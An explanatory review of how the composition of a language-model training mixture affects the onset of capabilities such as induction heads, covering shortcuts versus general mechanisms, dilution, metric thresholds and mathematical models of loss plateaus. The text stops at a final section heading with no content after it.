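# How the composition of a training mixture shifts when capabilities emerge

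## What a training mixture is, and how the onset of a capability is measured

A training mixture is the set of data sources used to train a model, together with the share that each source contributes. For a large language model, the sources are usually web pages, code, books, scientific papers and text in several languages. The shares influence what the finished model does well. Some abilities appear abruptly during training, after a long stretch with little visible progress, and changing the data can make them appear earlier, later or not at all.

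A network can often get the right answers on its training data in more than one way. It may learn a shortcut, a simple rule that predicts correctly on some of the data but fails where the pattern it relies on is absent. Or it may learn a general mechanism, a computation that solves the task in every case of interest. Research on mixtures and capabilities examines how the balance of the data affects which of the two the network learns.

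### Training on a mixture

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In training, the loss on each token is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The loss is 0.69 nats when p is one half and close to zero when p is close to 1. At each step, an optimizer such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam takes a batch of examples and adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the average loss on that batch.

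Because the loss is an average, each source counts toward it in proportion to its share of the mixture. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines a mixture of n sources by non-negative weights k₁, …, kₙ that sum to one. Each weight is the probability that the next training example comes from that source. Static mixing keeps the weights constant, while dynamic mixing changes them during training. A common default sets each weight in proportion to the size of the source. Developers of multilingual models often flatten that distribution by raising every share to the power 1/T and rescaling. With T = 3.33, which several of them have used, a split of 90 to 10 becomes about 66 to 34.

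### One pattern, two solutions

When a text contains the pair A B and A appears again later, B is a good guess for what comes next. In a detective story, A might be "Inspector" and B "Kowalski". A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, has at least two ways to make this guess. Both use attention heads, components that assign weights to earlier positions in the text and copy information from those with the most weight. A head can choose these positions by their content or by their location.

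An induction head attends to tokens based on their content. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two behaviours on a random sequence of tokens that repeats: the head attends to the token that followed the current one last time, and it raises the probability of that token as the next prediction. Two heads in different layers produce this behaviour. The earlier head writes into each position the identity of the previous token, so if B follows A, B's position carries the information "preceded by A". When A appears again, the later head uses this information to attend to B and copy it. This works for any A and B, at any distance that fits in the context. It is a simple case of in-context learning, where a model solves a task from information in the prompt without any change to its weights.

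If B is always the same distance from the second A, a head can ignore content and copy from that distance. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a slightly more complex version, in which each training sequence has the same number of filler tokens before the first A as between the AB pair and the second A. With four filler tokens in each gap, B is the sixth token and the second A is the eleventh. In general, when the second A is at position T, the answer is at position (T + 1)/2. A network that has learned this formula reaches 100% accuracy on the training sequences, as does a network with an induction head.

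Training accuracy therefore cannot show which mechanism formed, but an out-of-distribution test can, because the two mechanisms give different answers on its inputs. If the first gap has two filler tokens and the second has six, the second A is still the eleventh token, but B is now the fourth. The positional rule copies the sixth token, which is now filler, while the induction head still finds B.

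Experimenters can easily introduce a positional shortcut by accident. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language to measure when induction emerges, and found in preliminary testing that the first design let the models use position instead of induction. Varying the distance between repetitions removed this shortcut.

### Four outcomes

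A change of mixture can alter four things, and many studies measure only one of them:

- onset, the training step or token count at which a capability first passes a stated criterion;
- whether the capability appears at all within the run;
- which mechanism produces the correct answers;
- final performance, meaning how well the model does on a stated test at the end of a fixed training budget.

Onset, the speed of strengthening after it, and final loss can change separately. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) varied the share of text passages in which some pair of tokens repeats. The onset of induction heads did not move detectably, but the heads strengthened faster after onset when repetition was more common. In other runs, where repeated pairs were too rare or too unreliable, the heads never formed. Larger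 batches brought earlier onset, but final loss fell only up to a batch of 64 sequences and then rose, so an earlier onset did not guarantee a better model. Kawata and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer learns the induction head rather than the positional rule when the distances are varied enough.

When a capability emerges and whether it can emerge are the easiest questions to confuse, because a run that stops just before onset looks the same as one in which the capability could never have formed. Howe distinguishes the two by also training networks that cannot acquire induction, because they have only one layer or because their data contain no repetition.

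The word "emergence" is also used in two senses. In the experiments above, it means that an ability appears during one training run. In much of the literature on large language models, it means that larger models have an ability that smaller models of the same family lack. A sudden rise over training time does not imply a sudden rise with model size, or the reverse. Induction, for example, arrives abruptly within a run, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models of Olsson and colleagues, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). But in the public Pythia models that Howe examined, from 70 million to 410 million parameters, it arrived at about the same token count in every size, so a chart of the finished models against size would not show induction emerging.

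The average loss can fall smoothly even when the loss on individual subtasks drops suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks of unequal frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, and these drops added up to a smooth curve.

### How a threshold can manufacture a jump

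Some reported jumps in capability come from how the test is scored. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued this about emergence across model sizes. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, a model that gets each token right with probability p has an accuracy of about p to the power L, assuming errors are independent. For a five-token answer, p = 0.3 gives an accuracy of 0.2%, p = 0.5 gives 3%, p = 0.7 gives 17% and p = 0.9 gives 59%. The per-token probability rises in even steps, but the score stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A small test exaggerates the jump, because a model with 0.2% accuracy will usually get none of a hundred questions right and so appear to lack the ability entirely.

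Counting how many tokens are wrong removes the effect: the expected number is about L(1 − p), which falls from 3.5 to 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5 in the same example. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic in a similar way, the jumps turned into steady improvement. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities previously identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is all-or-nothing even for a single answer, since the model earns a point only when the right option has the highest probability. The Brier score changes smoothly because it measures squared error on the probabilities themselves.

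This argument is strong for those benchmarks but weaker for emergence in general. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and later results support their caution. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice exams rose sharply once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, whether performance was measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct choice or the Brier score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares networks that differ only in their seed, the random number that fixes initial weights and data order. On an addition task, their results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token, so a threshold in the metric cannot have produced the clusters.

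The arithmetic of Schaeffer and colleagues also applies to a single run, with training steps in place of model size, so dating an onset requires a measure that registers partial progress. Induction has several such measures. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head gives to the correct earlier token when a random sequence repeats. The mean rank of the correct token is its average position in the model's ranked list of candidates. Accuracy is less useful because, as Aoyama and colleagues point out, it does not register a rise from last place among 50,257 tokens to second. In their example run, accuracy rose slightly later than the other measures.

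A continuous measure still needs a rule for deciding which point in training counts as the onset. Aoyama and colleagues fit straight segments to the prefix-matching curve and take the first bend. Howe requires an advantage of at least 2 nats in predicting repeated sequences at two consecutive evaluations. An earlier version of Howe's rule set the threshold at half of each run's maximum, but it failed when one model produced an outlier late in training. Relative thresholds look especially risky for comparing mixtures, because half the maximum can be a different level of skill in each mixture. Training loss is a poor way to time onset for a similar reason. The test has to be the same for every mixture, but training loss is averaged over different data in each one.

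Onset also varies with the random seed. Howe's 30 networks, which had identical settings but different seeds, reached onset anywhere between 5,650 and 7,400 steps. In a setting like that, a 20% difference between two single runs is not evidence that the data had an effect. Whether onset is earlier can also depend on whether training is measured in steps or tokens. In the experiments of Aoyama and colleagues, a larger batch led to onset after fewer steps but more tokens.

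### What a shortcut leaves to learn

As a hypothetical example, suppose every document has the form A B … A, with B drawn from 512 equally likely tokens. A model that can only guess what follows the last A gives each of these tokens a probability of 1/512, so its loss is ln 512 = 6.24 nats. With a working induction head, the loss is almost zero, so the head lowers the loss by about 6.24 nats per document.

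Now suppose that position alone solves a share s of the documents, and that the model can tell these documents from the rest, say by their opening token. Once the model has learned the positional rule, its loss is zero on those documents and 6.24 nats on the others. Induction can then reduce the average loss over the mixture by 6.24(1 − s) nats, which is 3.12 nats at s = 0.5 and 0.62 at s = 0.9. If the model cannot tell the documents apart, the positional rule is sometimes wrong, and induction can reduce the loss by somewhat more, about 3.81 nats at s = 0.5 and 0.95 at s = 0.9.

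Adding shortcut documents to a mixture can delay the general mechanism through dilution alone, because fewer examples per step require that mechanism. At s = 0.9, a batch of 100 documents contains only ten that require induction. If the head needs 50,000 such documents to form, a mixture made up entirely of them supplies that number in 500 steps, while the mixture with s = 0.9 takes 5,000. The delay would still be tenfold if the other 90 documents were unrelated filler with no pattern to exploit, so a delay of this size doesn't show that the shortcut suppresses the general mechanism by taking away its reward.

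To show that a shortcut competes with the general mechanism, then, an experimenter has to find a longer delay than dilution alone would cause. The natural control is a run in which neutral text replaces the shortcut documents at the same share. Induction might also emerge earlier with the positional documents than in the control, because induction solves them too, and training on them reinforces it until the network has learned the positional rule.

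A tenfold delay at a tenth of the share is only a reference point. In the experiment with 500 subtasks, Michaud and colleagues expected the number of steps to grow in inverse proportion to a subtask's frequency. They measured an exponent of −0.81 instead of −1, so a subtask with a tenth of the share took about 6.5 times as many steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found a much larger departure. They trained a network with Adam on two independent tasks, one ten times rarer than the other, and the rare task took only about twice as long to learn. In their simplified mathematical model, the delay is roughly inverse to the share under plain SGD and grows more slowly under Adam. A likely reason is that Adam rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so a rare task's weak signal can still move the weights quickly once the common task has stopped producing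 a strong one. The control run therefore needs the same optimizer as the run it is meant to explain, since a fivefold delay at a tenth of the share would be less than dilution predicts under SGD but might be well above what it predicts under Adam.

### Replacing data and adding data

An experimenter can reach s = 0.9 under a fixed or an enlarged budget, and the choice can determine whether a capability appears. Suppose the original data is a million documents that all require induction. Under a fixed budget, positional documents replace 900,000 of them. Under an enlarged budget, the experimenter keeps the whole million and adds nine million positional documents. The two runs have the same mixture weights and the same typical batch, so they should behave alike for the first million documents, provided the learning rate follows the same course. But if the head needs 200,000 documents that require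 induction, it never forms in the fixed-budget run, which has only 100,000, and it forms a fifth of the way through the enlarged one.

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, ran both designs on real text in 30 languages, with models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. In one series they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less of everything else. In the smaller model, the loss on the other languages held steady up to about 40% English and then worsened. In the other series they kept 90 billion tokens of non-English text and added English, up to a total of 225 billion. The loss on the other languages was largely unaffected even at 60% English. The harm in the first series therefore seems to have come from having less non-English text, not from the English itself. Foroutan and colleagues measured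 only final performance, so their result doesn't show whether the added English delayed any capability during training.

Neither design isolates the effect of a single source. Mao and Du (2026) stress in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* that the shares of a fixed budget must sum to one, so raising one source always lowers another, and the experiment measures the effect of the substitution. Replacing web text with code is a different treatment from replacing books with the same amount of code. Adding data avoids the substitution but lengthens the run, so a capability may appear simply because training lasted longer.

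## Mathematical models of waiting time and of the choice between solutions

Dilution explains a delay by the number of relevant examples a network has seen. It does not explain why a capability needs so many examples, why it then appears abruptly, or which of two workable solutions the network learns. Two groups have studied these questions using transformers simple enough for their training to be analyzed mathematically. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, derived how long a network takes to learn which token in a long sequence matters. Kawata and colleagues derived when training produces an induction head and when it produces the positional rule.

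### Why attention has to wait

The task in the waiting-time model is single-location linear regression. Each input is a sequence of T random d-dimensional vectors. The correct answer is W\*x_T, where x_T is the last vector and W\* is a fixed d × d matrix. The other T − 1 vectors are noise. The network takes a weighted average of all T vectors and multiplies it by its own matrix W. The weights, called attention, are a softmax of T trainable scores, so they are positive and sum to one. The network has to learn to put all its attention on the last vector and to make W equal to W\*.

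At the start, W is zero and all scores are equal, so each vector gets attention 1/T. Zucchet and colleagues assume long sequences, large d and gradient descent in infinitely small steps on the average loss. Under these assumptions, two numbers fully describe the state of the network. One is w, the component of W in the direction of W\*, which must grow from 0 to √d. The other is Δa, the score of the last vector minus the score of any other vector. The attention on the last vector is α = 1/(1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δa)).

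Attention cannot move first. While W is zero, the output is zero wherever the network attends, so a shift of attention does not change the loss and Δa receives no gradient. W does receive a gradient from the first moment, but a weak one, because the relevant vector makes up only 1/T of the average that W acts on. Once w is above zero, more attention to the last vector improves the output, so Δa starts to rise. Higher attention then gives the relevant vector a larger share of the average, which speeds up w, which in turn speeds up Δa. Close to the start, the equations are

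dw/dt = (1 + Δa)/(T√d)

dΔa/dt = w/(T√d)

With λ = 1/(T√d), their solution is w = sinh(λt) and Δa = cosh(λt) − 1. At small t, attention lags behind the weights because w grows in proportion to t and Δa only in proportion to t².

Everything happens at the rate λ. The factor T comes from the relevant vector being one among T. The factor √d comes from the size of the gradient on W: each component of an input has variance 1/d, which weakens the pull towards W\* by a factor of d, while the greater size of W\* makes up for only √d of that. The loss starts at ½ and follows ½(1 − λ sinh(2λt)), so the time it takes to fall by a share ε is approximately

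t = (T√d/2) · ln(2εT√d)

Plateau length grows roughly in proportion to T and to the square root of d. In simulations of the simplified network, Zucchet and colleagues fitted a plateau length of 1.51 · T^0.99 · d^0.49 for sequences without repetition, with an R² of 0.999.

The formula gives roughly the right scaling but overestimates the duration. For T = 512 and d = 64, T√d is 4,096, and the formula gives about 18,000 units for the time to lose 80% of the initial loss, while the fitted law gives about 5,600. The linear equations replace the softmax's e^Δa with 1 + Δa, so they underestimate how quickly attention grows once its score has risen. Keeping the exponential corrects this, in a short calculation that is not in the paper. The equations become dw/dt = λe^Δa and dΔa/dt = λwe^Δa. Dividing the second by the first and integrating gives Δa = w²/2, so dw/dt = λe^(w²/2), and w diverges at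 t = √(π/2)/λ, or about 1.25T√d. In the example, this is about 5,100 units. Keeping the exponential also removes the logarithm, which would have raised the measured exponent of T to about 1.1.

The same equations show that a loss curve reveals little during the plateau. At 4,096 units, about four fifths of the way to the jump, attention on the last vector has risen only from 0.2% to about 0.4%, and the loss has fallen by about 0.1%.

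### How repetition changes the wait

Zucchet and colleagues then add two kinds of repetition. With in-context repetition, the relevant vector appears B times in the same sequence, always at the same positions. The copies together start with attention B/T instead of 1/T, so λ becomes B/(T√d) and the plateau shortens by a factor of B. A sequence of 512 vectors with four copies of the relevant one behaves like a sequence of 128. The simulations agree closely, with a fitted exponent of −0.99 for B. However, they measure the loss on data that contain the copies, because this network assigns its scores by position and cannot handle sequences without the copies.

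Cross-sample repetition is a mixture weight in the literal sense. In a share p of the training sequences, the relevant vector is always the same fixed vector, and in the rest it is random as before. The network needs only one direction of W to answer the repeated sequences, and it learns that direction quickly. This gives attention an early reason to move to the last position, and attention there helps W to learn all its other directions. The plateau length becomes proportional to

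T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

The formula gives a plateau length of T√d at p = 0 and T at p = 1. A repeated share of 20% shortens the plateau by a factor of 1.8 when d = 64 and by a factor of 6.4 when d = 1,024. Smaller shares have little effect. At d = 64, the formula gives no gain at 3% and a factor of only 1.2 at 10%. In simulations, the plateau length followed the formula raised to the power 1.02, with an R² of 0.992, even though the test data contained no repetition.

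The plateau gets shorter even though, at p = 0.2, only 80% of the sequences train the other directions of W. Dilution alone should make learning those directions take 1.25 times as long. The plateau shortens because the easy and hard sequences require the same attention pattern, so training on the easy ones also helps with the hard ones. A positional shortcut that competes with an induction head may not help in this way, because the two attend by different rules.

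The gain is also temporary. After the plateau, the network learns the random directions at a rate proportional to 1 − p, so more repetition ends the plateau sooner but slows the learning that follows. Repetition also makes learning start earlier in associative recall, a task that transformers usually solve with an induction head, but too much repetition causes overfitting.

### How far the result carries over to a transformer

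To test the theory on a more realistic network, Zucchet and colleagues used Adam to train a two-layer, four-head transformer. They placed the relevant vector at a random position in each sequence and marked it with an extra input feature. The plateau and the sudden drop remained, and power laws still fitted well, but the exponents changed substantially. The table gives the exponents for this experiment and several variations.

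| Setting | Exponent of T | Exponent of d |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified network, gradient descent | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Transformer, two layers and four heads, Adam | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| Transformer, one layer and one head, SGD | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Transformer, one layer and one head, Adam | 0.57 | 1.31 |
| Variation with relevant position random | 0.58 | 1.31 |
| Variation with relevant position fixed | 0.29 | 1.22 |

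In the two-layer transformer, doubling the sequence length T multiplies the plateau by 1.7, close to the simplified network's factor of 2. Quadrupling d multiplies it by 6, compared with 2 in the simplified network. The optimizer explains much of the difference in the exponent of T, since SGD brings it back to about 1. Adam also reduced the penalty for rarity in the two-task experiment of Liu and colleagues. The exponent of d is harder to explain, since it stayed between 1.2 and 1.45 in every variation, well above the simplified network's one half. So the theory predicts which changes to the data lengthen the plateau, but not by how much in a new architecture. For cross-sample repetition, the transformer's plateau did not follow a power law, although more repetition still shortened it.

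*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports the link between waiting time and the search for a few relevant tokens. It reports that difficulty depends on context length and on how few of the tokens the network has to attend to. It also reports that more attention heads make learning more efficient, whereas in the experiments of Zucchet and colleagues more heads slightly lengthened the plateau. Their result is weaker because they had not retuned the learning rate for each size. A larger difference is that the equations above are deterministic and give a single onset time for each mixture, while the 2026 paper finds that capabilities appear at random times in training, with larger models acquiring them earlier only on average. The theory is therefore best read as describing a typical run.

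Induction needs two sparse attention patterns, one for each head in the circuit. In the associative recall experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, onset time grew as the number of token pairs in the context raised to the power 2.25. They suggest that each pattern adds to the exponent because the network has to learn the two jointly. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) derives a similar law for a simplified induction head. The head's training dynamics can be described by three parameters that always emerge in the same order, and the time until all three exceed one half grows with the square of the number of pairs. In *How does data shape learning?*, a talk about this research, Zucchet (2025) notes that learning time can grow exponentially with the depth of the circuit, so longer chains of attention patterns could take far longer to learn.

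The waiting-time model assumes unlimited data, so a long enough run always succeeds. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) considers limited data. It calculates which attention pattern a training set of a given size makes most probable, regardless of whether an optimizer would find that pattern. For a copying task, the candidates are uniform attention and attention to the token that predicts the next one. The second pattern emerges through a sharp transition as the training set grows. The calculation therefore predicts whether a capability can appear, and this prediction would matter most when new data replace old data under a fixed budget.

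The simplified network also has no partial solution to learn during the plateau, whereas real networks often do. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found that shallow transformers often hold an interpretable partial solution during the plateau, and that slow learning of the attention pattern is a key bottleneck. A partial solution can be a shortcut, and experiments by Zucchet and colleagues indicate that networks learn positional shortcuts easily. By their fitted laws, with T = 256 and d = 64, the plateau lasts about 3,400 steps when the relevant token is always in the same position and about 8,300 when the network must recognise it by its marker.

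### One gradient step, two rules

Kawata and colleagues study a task in which solutions based on position compete directly with solutions based on content. Their trigger-output task is the equal-gap version of the A B … A pattern, with A called the trigger and B the output. The vocabulary contains N_trg possible triggers. With ℓ filler tokens in each gap, the second trigger is at position 2ℓ + 3 and the answer is at ℓ + 2. The mixture is the distribution of gaps, where q(ℓ) is the share of sequences with gap ℓ. To pass the out-of-distribution test, a network must answer correctly for every pair of gaps that fits in the context.

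The network has a single attention layer. The input at each position contains the position number, the token there and the token before it. Including the previous token replaces the earlier head in an induction circuit, so the network has to learn only the matching step. Training consists of one large gradient step on the matrix that determines what attention copies to the output, followed by one on the matrix that determines where the network attends.

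The step on the output matrix teaches the network that tokens present in the context are likely answers. After it, more attention to the answer's position would lower the loss, so the step on the attention matrix strengthens links between the features of the last position and the features of the answer's position. The last position has a number, 2ℓ + 3, and holds the trigger. The answer's position has a number, ℓ + 2, and has the trigger as its previous token. The gradient therefore writes two rules at once:

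- from position 2ℓ + 3, attend to position ℓ + 2;
- from a trigger, attend to whatever followed that trigger before.

The gradient writes some further links, which Kawata and colleagues set aside in their informal explanation but include in the proof.

With one gap and one trigger, the positional rule and the content rule have the same strength, proportional to 1/T, because uniform attention gives the answer's position a share of 1/T at the start. They separate when the data vary. Only sequences with gap ℓ strengthen the positional rule for that gap, so its strength is about q(ℓ)/ℓ, up to a constant. Every sequence with a given trigger strengthens the same content rule, whatever its gap, so the contributions add up to the sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all gaps. The strongest positional rule divided by this sum is the max-sum ratio:

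R = max[q(ℓ)/ℓ] / Σ[q(ℓ)/ℓ]

Having several triggers weakens the content rule, because each trigger needs its own link and appears in only 1/N_trg of the sequences. The positional rule does not depend on the trigger, so every sequence with the right gap still contributes to it. The content rule should therefore dominate when R is below roughly 1/N_trg. The theorem confirms this up to constants, with two thresholds of order 1/N_trg. The trained network answers correctly for all gaps if R is below the lower threshold, but fails on some sequences with unequal gaps if R is above the upper one.

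More varied gaps therefore favour the induction head, while more triggers favour the shortcut, so a recommendation to diversify the data would need to specify which to vary.

### Working out the ratio for a mixture

If every sequence has gap 1, R is 1. If gaps 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally common, R is 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.48. If the four gaps are instead 10, 11, 12 and 13, R falls to about 0.28. Short gaps dominate the ratio because short sequences produce stronger rules, while longer gaps contribute similar amounts. The proof assumes gaps of at least 4, so the theorem does not cover the first two examples, which only illustrate R.

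Widening a range that starts at 1 is an inefficient way to lower R. With equally common gaps, such a range has to extend to 12,367 to bring R down to 0.1, while a range that starts at 10 has to extend only to 26.

Changing the shares also lowers R. If gaps 1, 2, 3 and 4 make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the mixture, q(ℓ)/ℓ is the same for all of them and R is 0.25, the lowest possible value for four gaps. Kawata and colleagues prove that shares that rise in proportion to the gap, up to a gap of N_trg, bring R down to 1/N_trg with the least compute. They measure compute as the average of ℓ², because the compute used by attention grows with the square of sequence length, and they leave out the number of training sequences. That omission matters because, in their finite-data version of the theorem, the number of sequences that guarantees the result with K equally common gaps grows at least in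 proportion to K.

### Tests of the choice model and its limits

In experiments with the one-layer network, Kawata and colleagues saw both rules in the attention matrix. With two triggers and a gap that was always 3, the matrix had a strong link from position 9 to position 5. With gaps from 3 to 8, it had several weaker positional links, and the link from each trigger to the token after it dominated. Across many combinations of shortest and longest gap, accuracy on unequal gaps tended to rise with the longest gap, and with more triggers the network needed a wider range of gaps to succeed. As expected, its wrong answers were often the token at the place where the answer would have been if the gaps were equal, or the token at the earliest place where answers had occurred in training.

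They then trained all the parameters of a three-layer transformer together with AdamW, without the previous token in the input. Wider ranges of gaps again raised accuracy on unequal gaps and reduced positional errors, though the transition was less sharp. This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on the two-step training or on the ready-made half of the induction head. But each run stopped once accuracy on the training distribution passed 90%, so the experiment compares networks that fit their training data about equally well. It does not show whether further training would have replaced the positional rule in a network that had learned it.

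The theorem leaves the same question open because it covers a training run of only two gradient steps, which has no plateau or onset time. It shows which solution wins early, but a longer run could reverse the result. It also assumes that N_trg grows more slowly than the cube root of the vocabulary size (about 37 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens), but in natural text almost any token can occur twice and serve as a trigger. Finally, the theorem uses absolute positions, and Kawata and colleagues name relative positions, which encode the distance between two tokens, as an open case.

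Together, the two models suggest that a mixture can favour the general mechanism and still delay it. Replacing gaps of 1 to 4 with gaps of 10 to 13 lowers R from 0.48 to 0.28 but raises the average sequence length from 8 tokens to 26. The plateau becomes about three times as long if waiting time is proportional to length, as in the regression model, and about ten times as long if it grows with the square of length, as the results on induction heads suggest. Keeping gaps of 1 to 4 but raising the shares of the longer ones lowers R even more, to 0.25, and raises the average length only to 9 tokens.

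## Controlled experiments in which a shortcut delays the general mechanism

Experimenters can study the delay directly by building a task with a known shortcut, varying how useful the shortcut is, and measuring when the general mechanism emerges. None of the three main experiments of this kind included the neutral-data control needed to distinguish competition from dilution, but each held something else constant, which gives at least a partial answer.

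### Single-token statistics before pair statistics

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token. The chains had two or three tokens, and every training sequence came from a new chain with random probabilities, so a model could predict well only by estimating those probabilities from the context.

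The best strategy uses pair statistics, counting which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the current token. If A has occurred eight times in a two-token chain and B followed it six times, the estimate for B is (6 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 70%. To do this, a transformer needs an induction head that counts over all matches. A simpler strategy uses single-token statistics, predicting each token with probability equal to its frequency so far, regardless of order.

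The models began with uniform predictions and quickly moved to predictions based on single-token statistics. They stayed near these for a long plateau, then moved to pair statistics as the loss dropped suddenly for a second time. One-layer transformers never got past single-token statistics, even with eight times as much training.

To test whether the plateau helps or hinders learning, Edelman and colleagues varied the training chains between two extremes and tested every model on the original chains. At one extreme, A and B had almost the same chance of repeating, so both were about equally common in the long run and single-token statistics were useless. Models trained on these chains learned pair statistics much faster and without the long plateau. At the other extreme, the next token hardly depended on the current one, so single-token statistics were close to optimal. Models learned more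 slowly when single-token statistics were more useful for prediction.

Slow learning at the second extreme is much like dilution, because pair statistics barely improve predictions there. Fast learning at the first extreme is harder to explain by dilution, because pair statistics improve predictions in almost every sequence there, as they do on the original chains, so the number of relevant examples is about the same.

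The total gain available is also about the same on both kinds of chain. By a short calculation that is not in the paper, pair statistics beat uniform guessing on long two-token sequences by 0.21 nats per token on the original chains and by 0.19 on chains where A and B repeat equally often. Single-token statistics already provide 0.13 of the 0.21 on the original chains, which leaves 0.08 for pair statistics to add, but they provide nothing on the other chains, where pair statistics can add the full 0.19. The result therefore fits the idea that a shortcut delays the general mechanism by leaving it much less room to improve predictions.

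A simplified model suggests a second kind of interference. It has one set of weights for how far back the earlier layer looks and another for which tokens the later layer matches. Pair statistics need the earlier layer to look one token back. After one gradient step from a uniform start, the later layer already favours the right matches, but the earlier layer favours the current position, as the single-token strategy requires. The earlier layer favours the previous token only after the second step. On chains where A and B repeat equally often, the leading term that favours the current position disappears. So the single-token solution at first moves the earlier layer's weights in the wrong direction. This may not be the whole explanation for transformers, since the simplified model spends little or no time on the plateau.

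The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Edelman and colleagues show it as training curves, and the final drop came at different steps in ten runs on the standard task that differed only in seed. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025), a follow-up, points out that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited data. With a limited number of chains, a network could memorize them, and memorization would be another solution competing with the general mechanism.

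### A spurious feature of adjustable strength

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, used a task that let them vary both the strength and the simplicity of the shortcut. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. In one version, the label is the product of ten particular entries, called the core feature. The shortcut is a spurious feature, the product of four other entries, which matches the label in a fraction λ of the training examples. At λ = 0.5 the shortcut carries no information about the label, and at λ = 0.9 a network that relies on it alone gets 90% of the training examples right. Products of fewer entries are easier to learn, so reducing the number of entries makes the shortcut simpler.

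Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network by SGD on fresh examples. They measured how long it took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature, or 97.5% accuracy, on balanced data where the spurious feature did not help. The network learned the core feature later when the spurious correlation (λ) was stronger or the spurious feature was simpler. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. The effect of λ was small up to a threshold and then rose steeply. Even at λ = 0.99, the shortcut only delayed the core feature, which the network eventually learned perfectly.

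The learned shortcut causes part of the delay by shrinking the gradient on the core part of the network. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label on a fraction λ of examples, and the network has learned to assign probability λ to the label the feature indicates. Its error is then 1 − λ on examples where the feature agrees with the label and λ on the others, which averages to 2λ(1 − λ). Without the spurious feature, the error would start at ½ on every example. The gradient is proportional to this error, so the shortcut multiplies the gradient by 4λ(1 − λ).

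Data with agreement λ are equivalent to a mixture in which the two features always agree in a share s = 2λ − 1 of examples and the rest are neutral. The dilution benchmark assumes that the always-agreeing examples teach the network nothing about the core feature, so learning it would take 1/(1 − s) times as long. The table compares this benchmark with the delay implied by the weaker gradient.

| Agreement λ | Share of always-agreeing examples | Delay from dilution | Delay from the weaker gradient |
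|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 1.25× | 1.04× |
| 0.75 | 50% | 2× | 1.3× |
| 0.90 | 80% | 5× | 2.8× |
| 0.99 | 98% | 50× | 25× |

By this calculation, the shortcut examples delay the core feature less than useless filler would. The network cannot distinguish the examples where the shortcut works from those where it fails, so it never becomes fully confident on any of them, and the examples where the features agree still supply half of the gradient. The weaker gradient also explains part of the threshold, since the implied delay stays small up to about λ = 0.8 and then rises quickly. Actual delays could be longer than the table implies, because the calculation describes a single moment in training. Qiu and colleagues suggest that neurons devoted to a strong spurious feature are also hard to unlearn.

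Their comparison of simple and complex spurious features is better evidence that the delay depends on the kind of shortcut as well as on dilution. At a fixed λ, the share of examples that require the core feature is the same for every spurious feature, but the simpler ones caused longer delays. This is probably because the network learns a simple shortcut sooner, so the core feature has to grow under the weaker gradient for longer. The comparison does not show that the total delay exceeds the dilution benchmark.

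The network usually kept the shortcut after learning the core feature. Separate groups of neurons computed the two features, and the spurious group stayed strong through extended training at high λ, even with regularization, but faded at λ around 0.6. The loss function explains why a strong shortcut persists. Before the network learns the core feature, the loss-minimizing weight on the spurious feature is ln(λ/(1 − λ)), and a short calculation shows that it falls only to half that value as the core prediction becomes very confident. At λ = 0.9 it goes from 2.2 to 1.1, and at 0.6 from 0.4 to 0.2. A network can therefore pass an out-of-distribution test while the shortcut still contributes to its output, because the core feature has a larger effect.

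Networks sometimes learn the core and spurious features at the same time rather than in two clear phases. This happened with staircase functions, in which learning the simple parts helps with the harder ones. The optimizer also affects how much a network relies on the shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured digits, and the networks learned the colour, which served as the shortcut, before the shape. Noise in the images increased reliance on colour, and smaller batches reduced it. Their theory gives a similar result for batch size, but it assumes from the start that the network contains separate parts for the shortcut and the core feature.

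### A positional rule with a known ceiling

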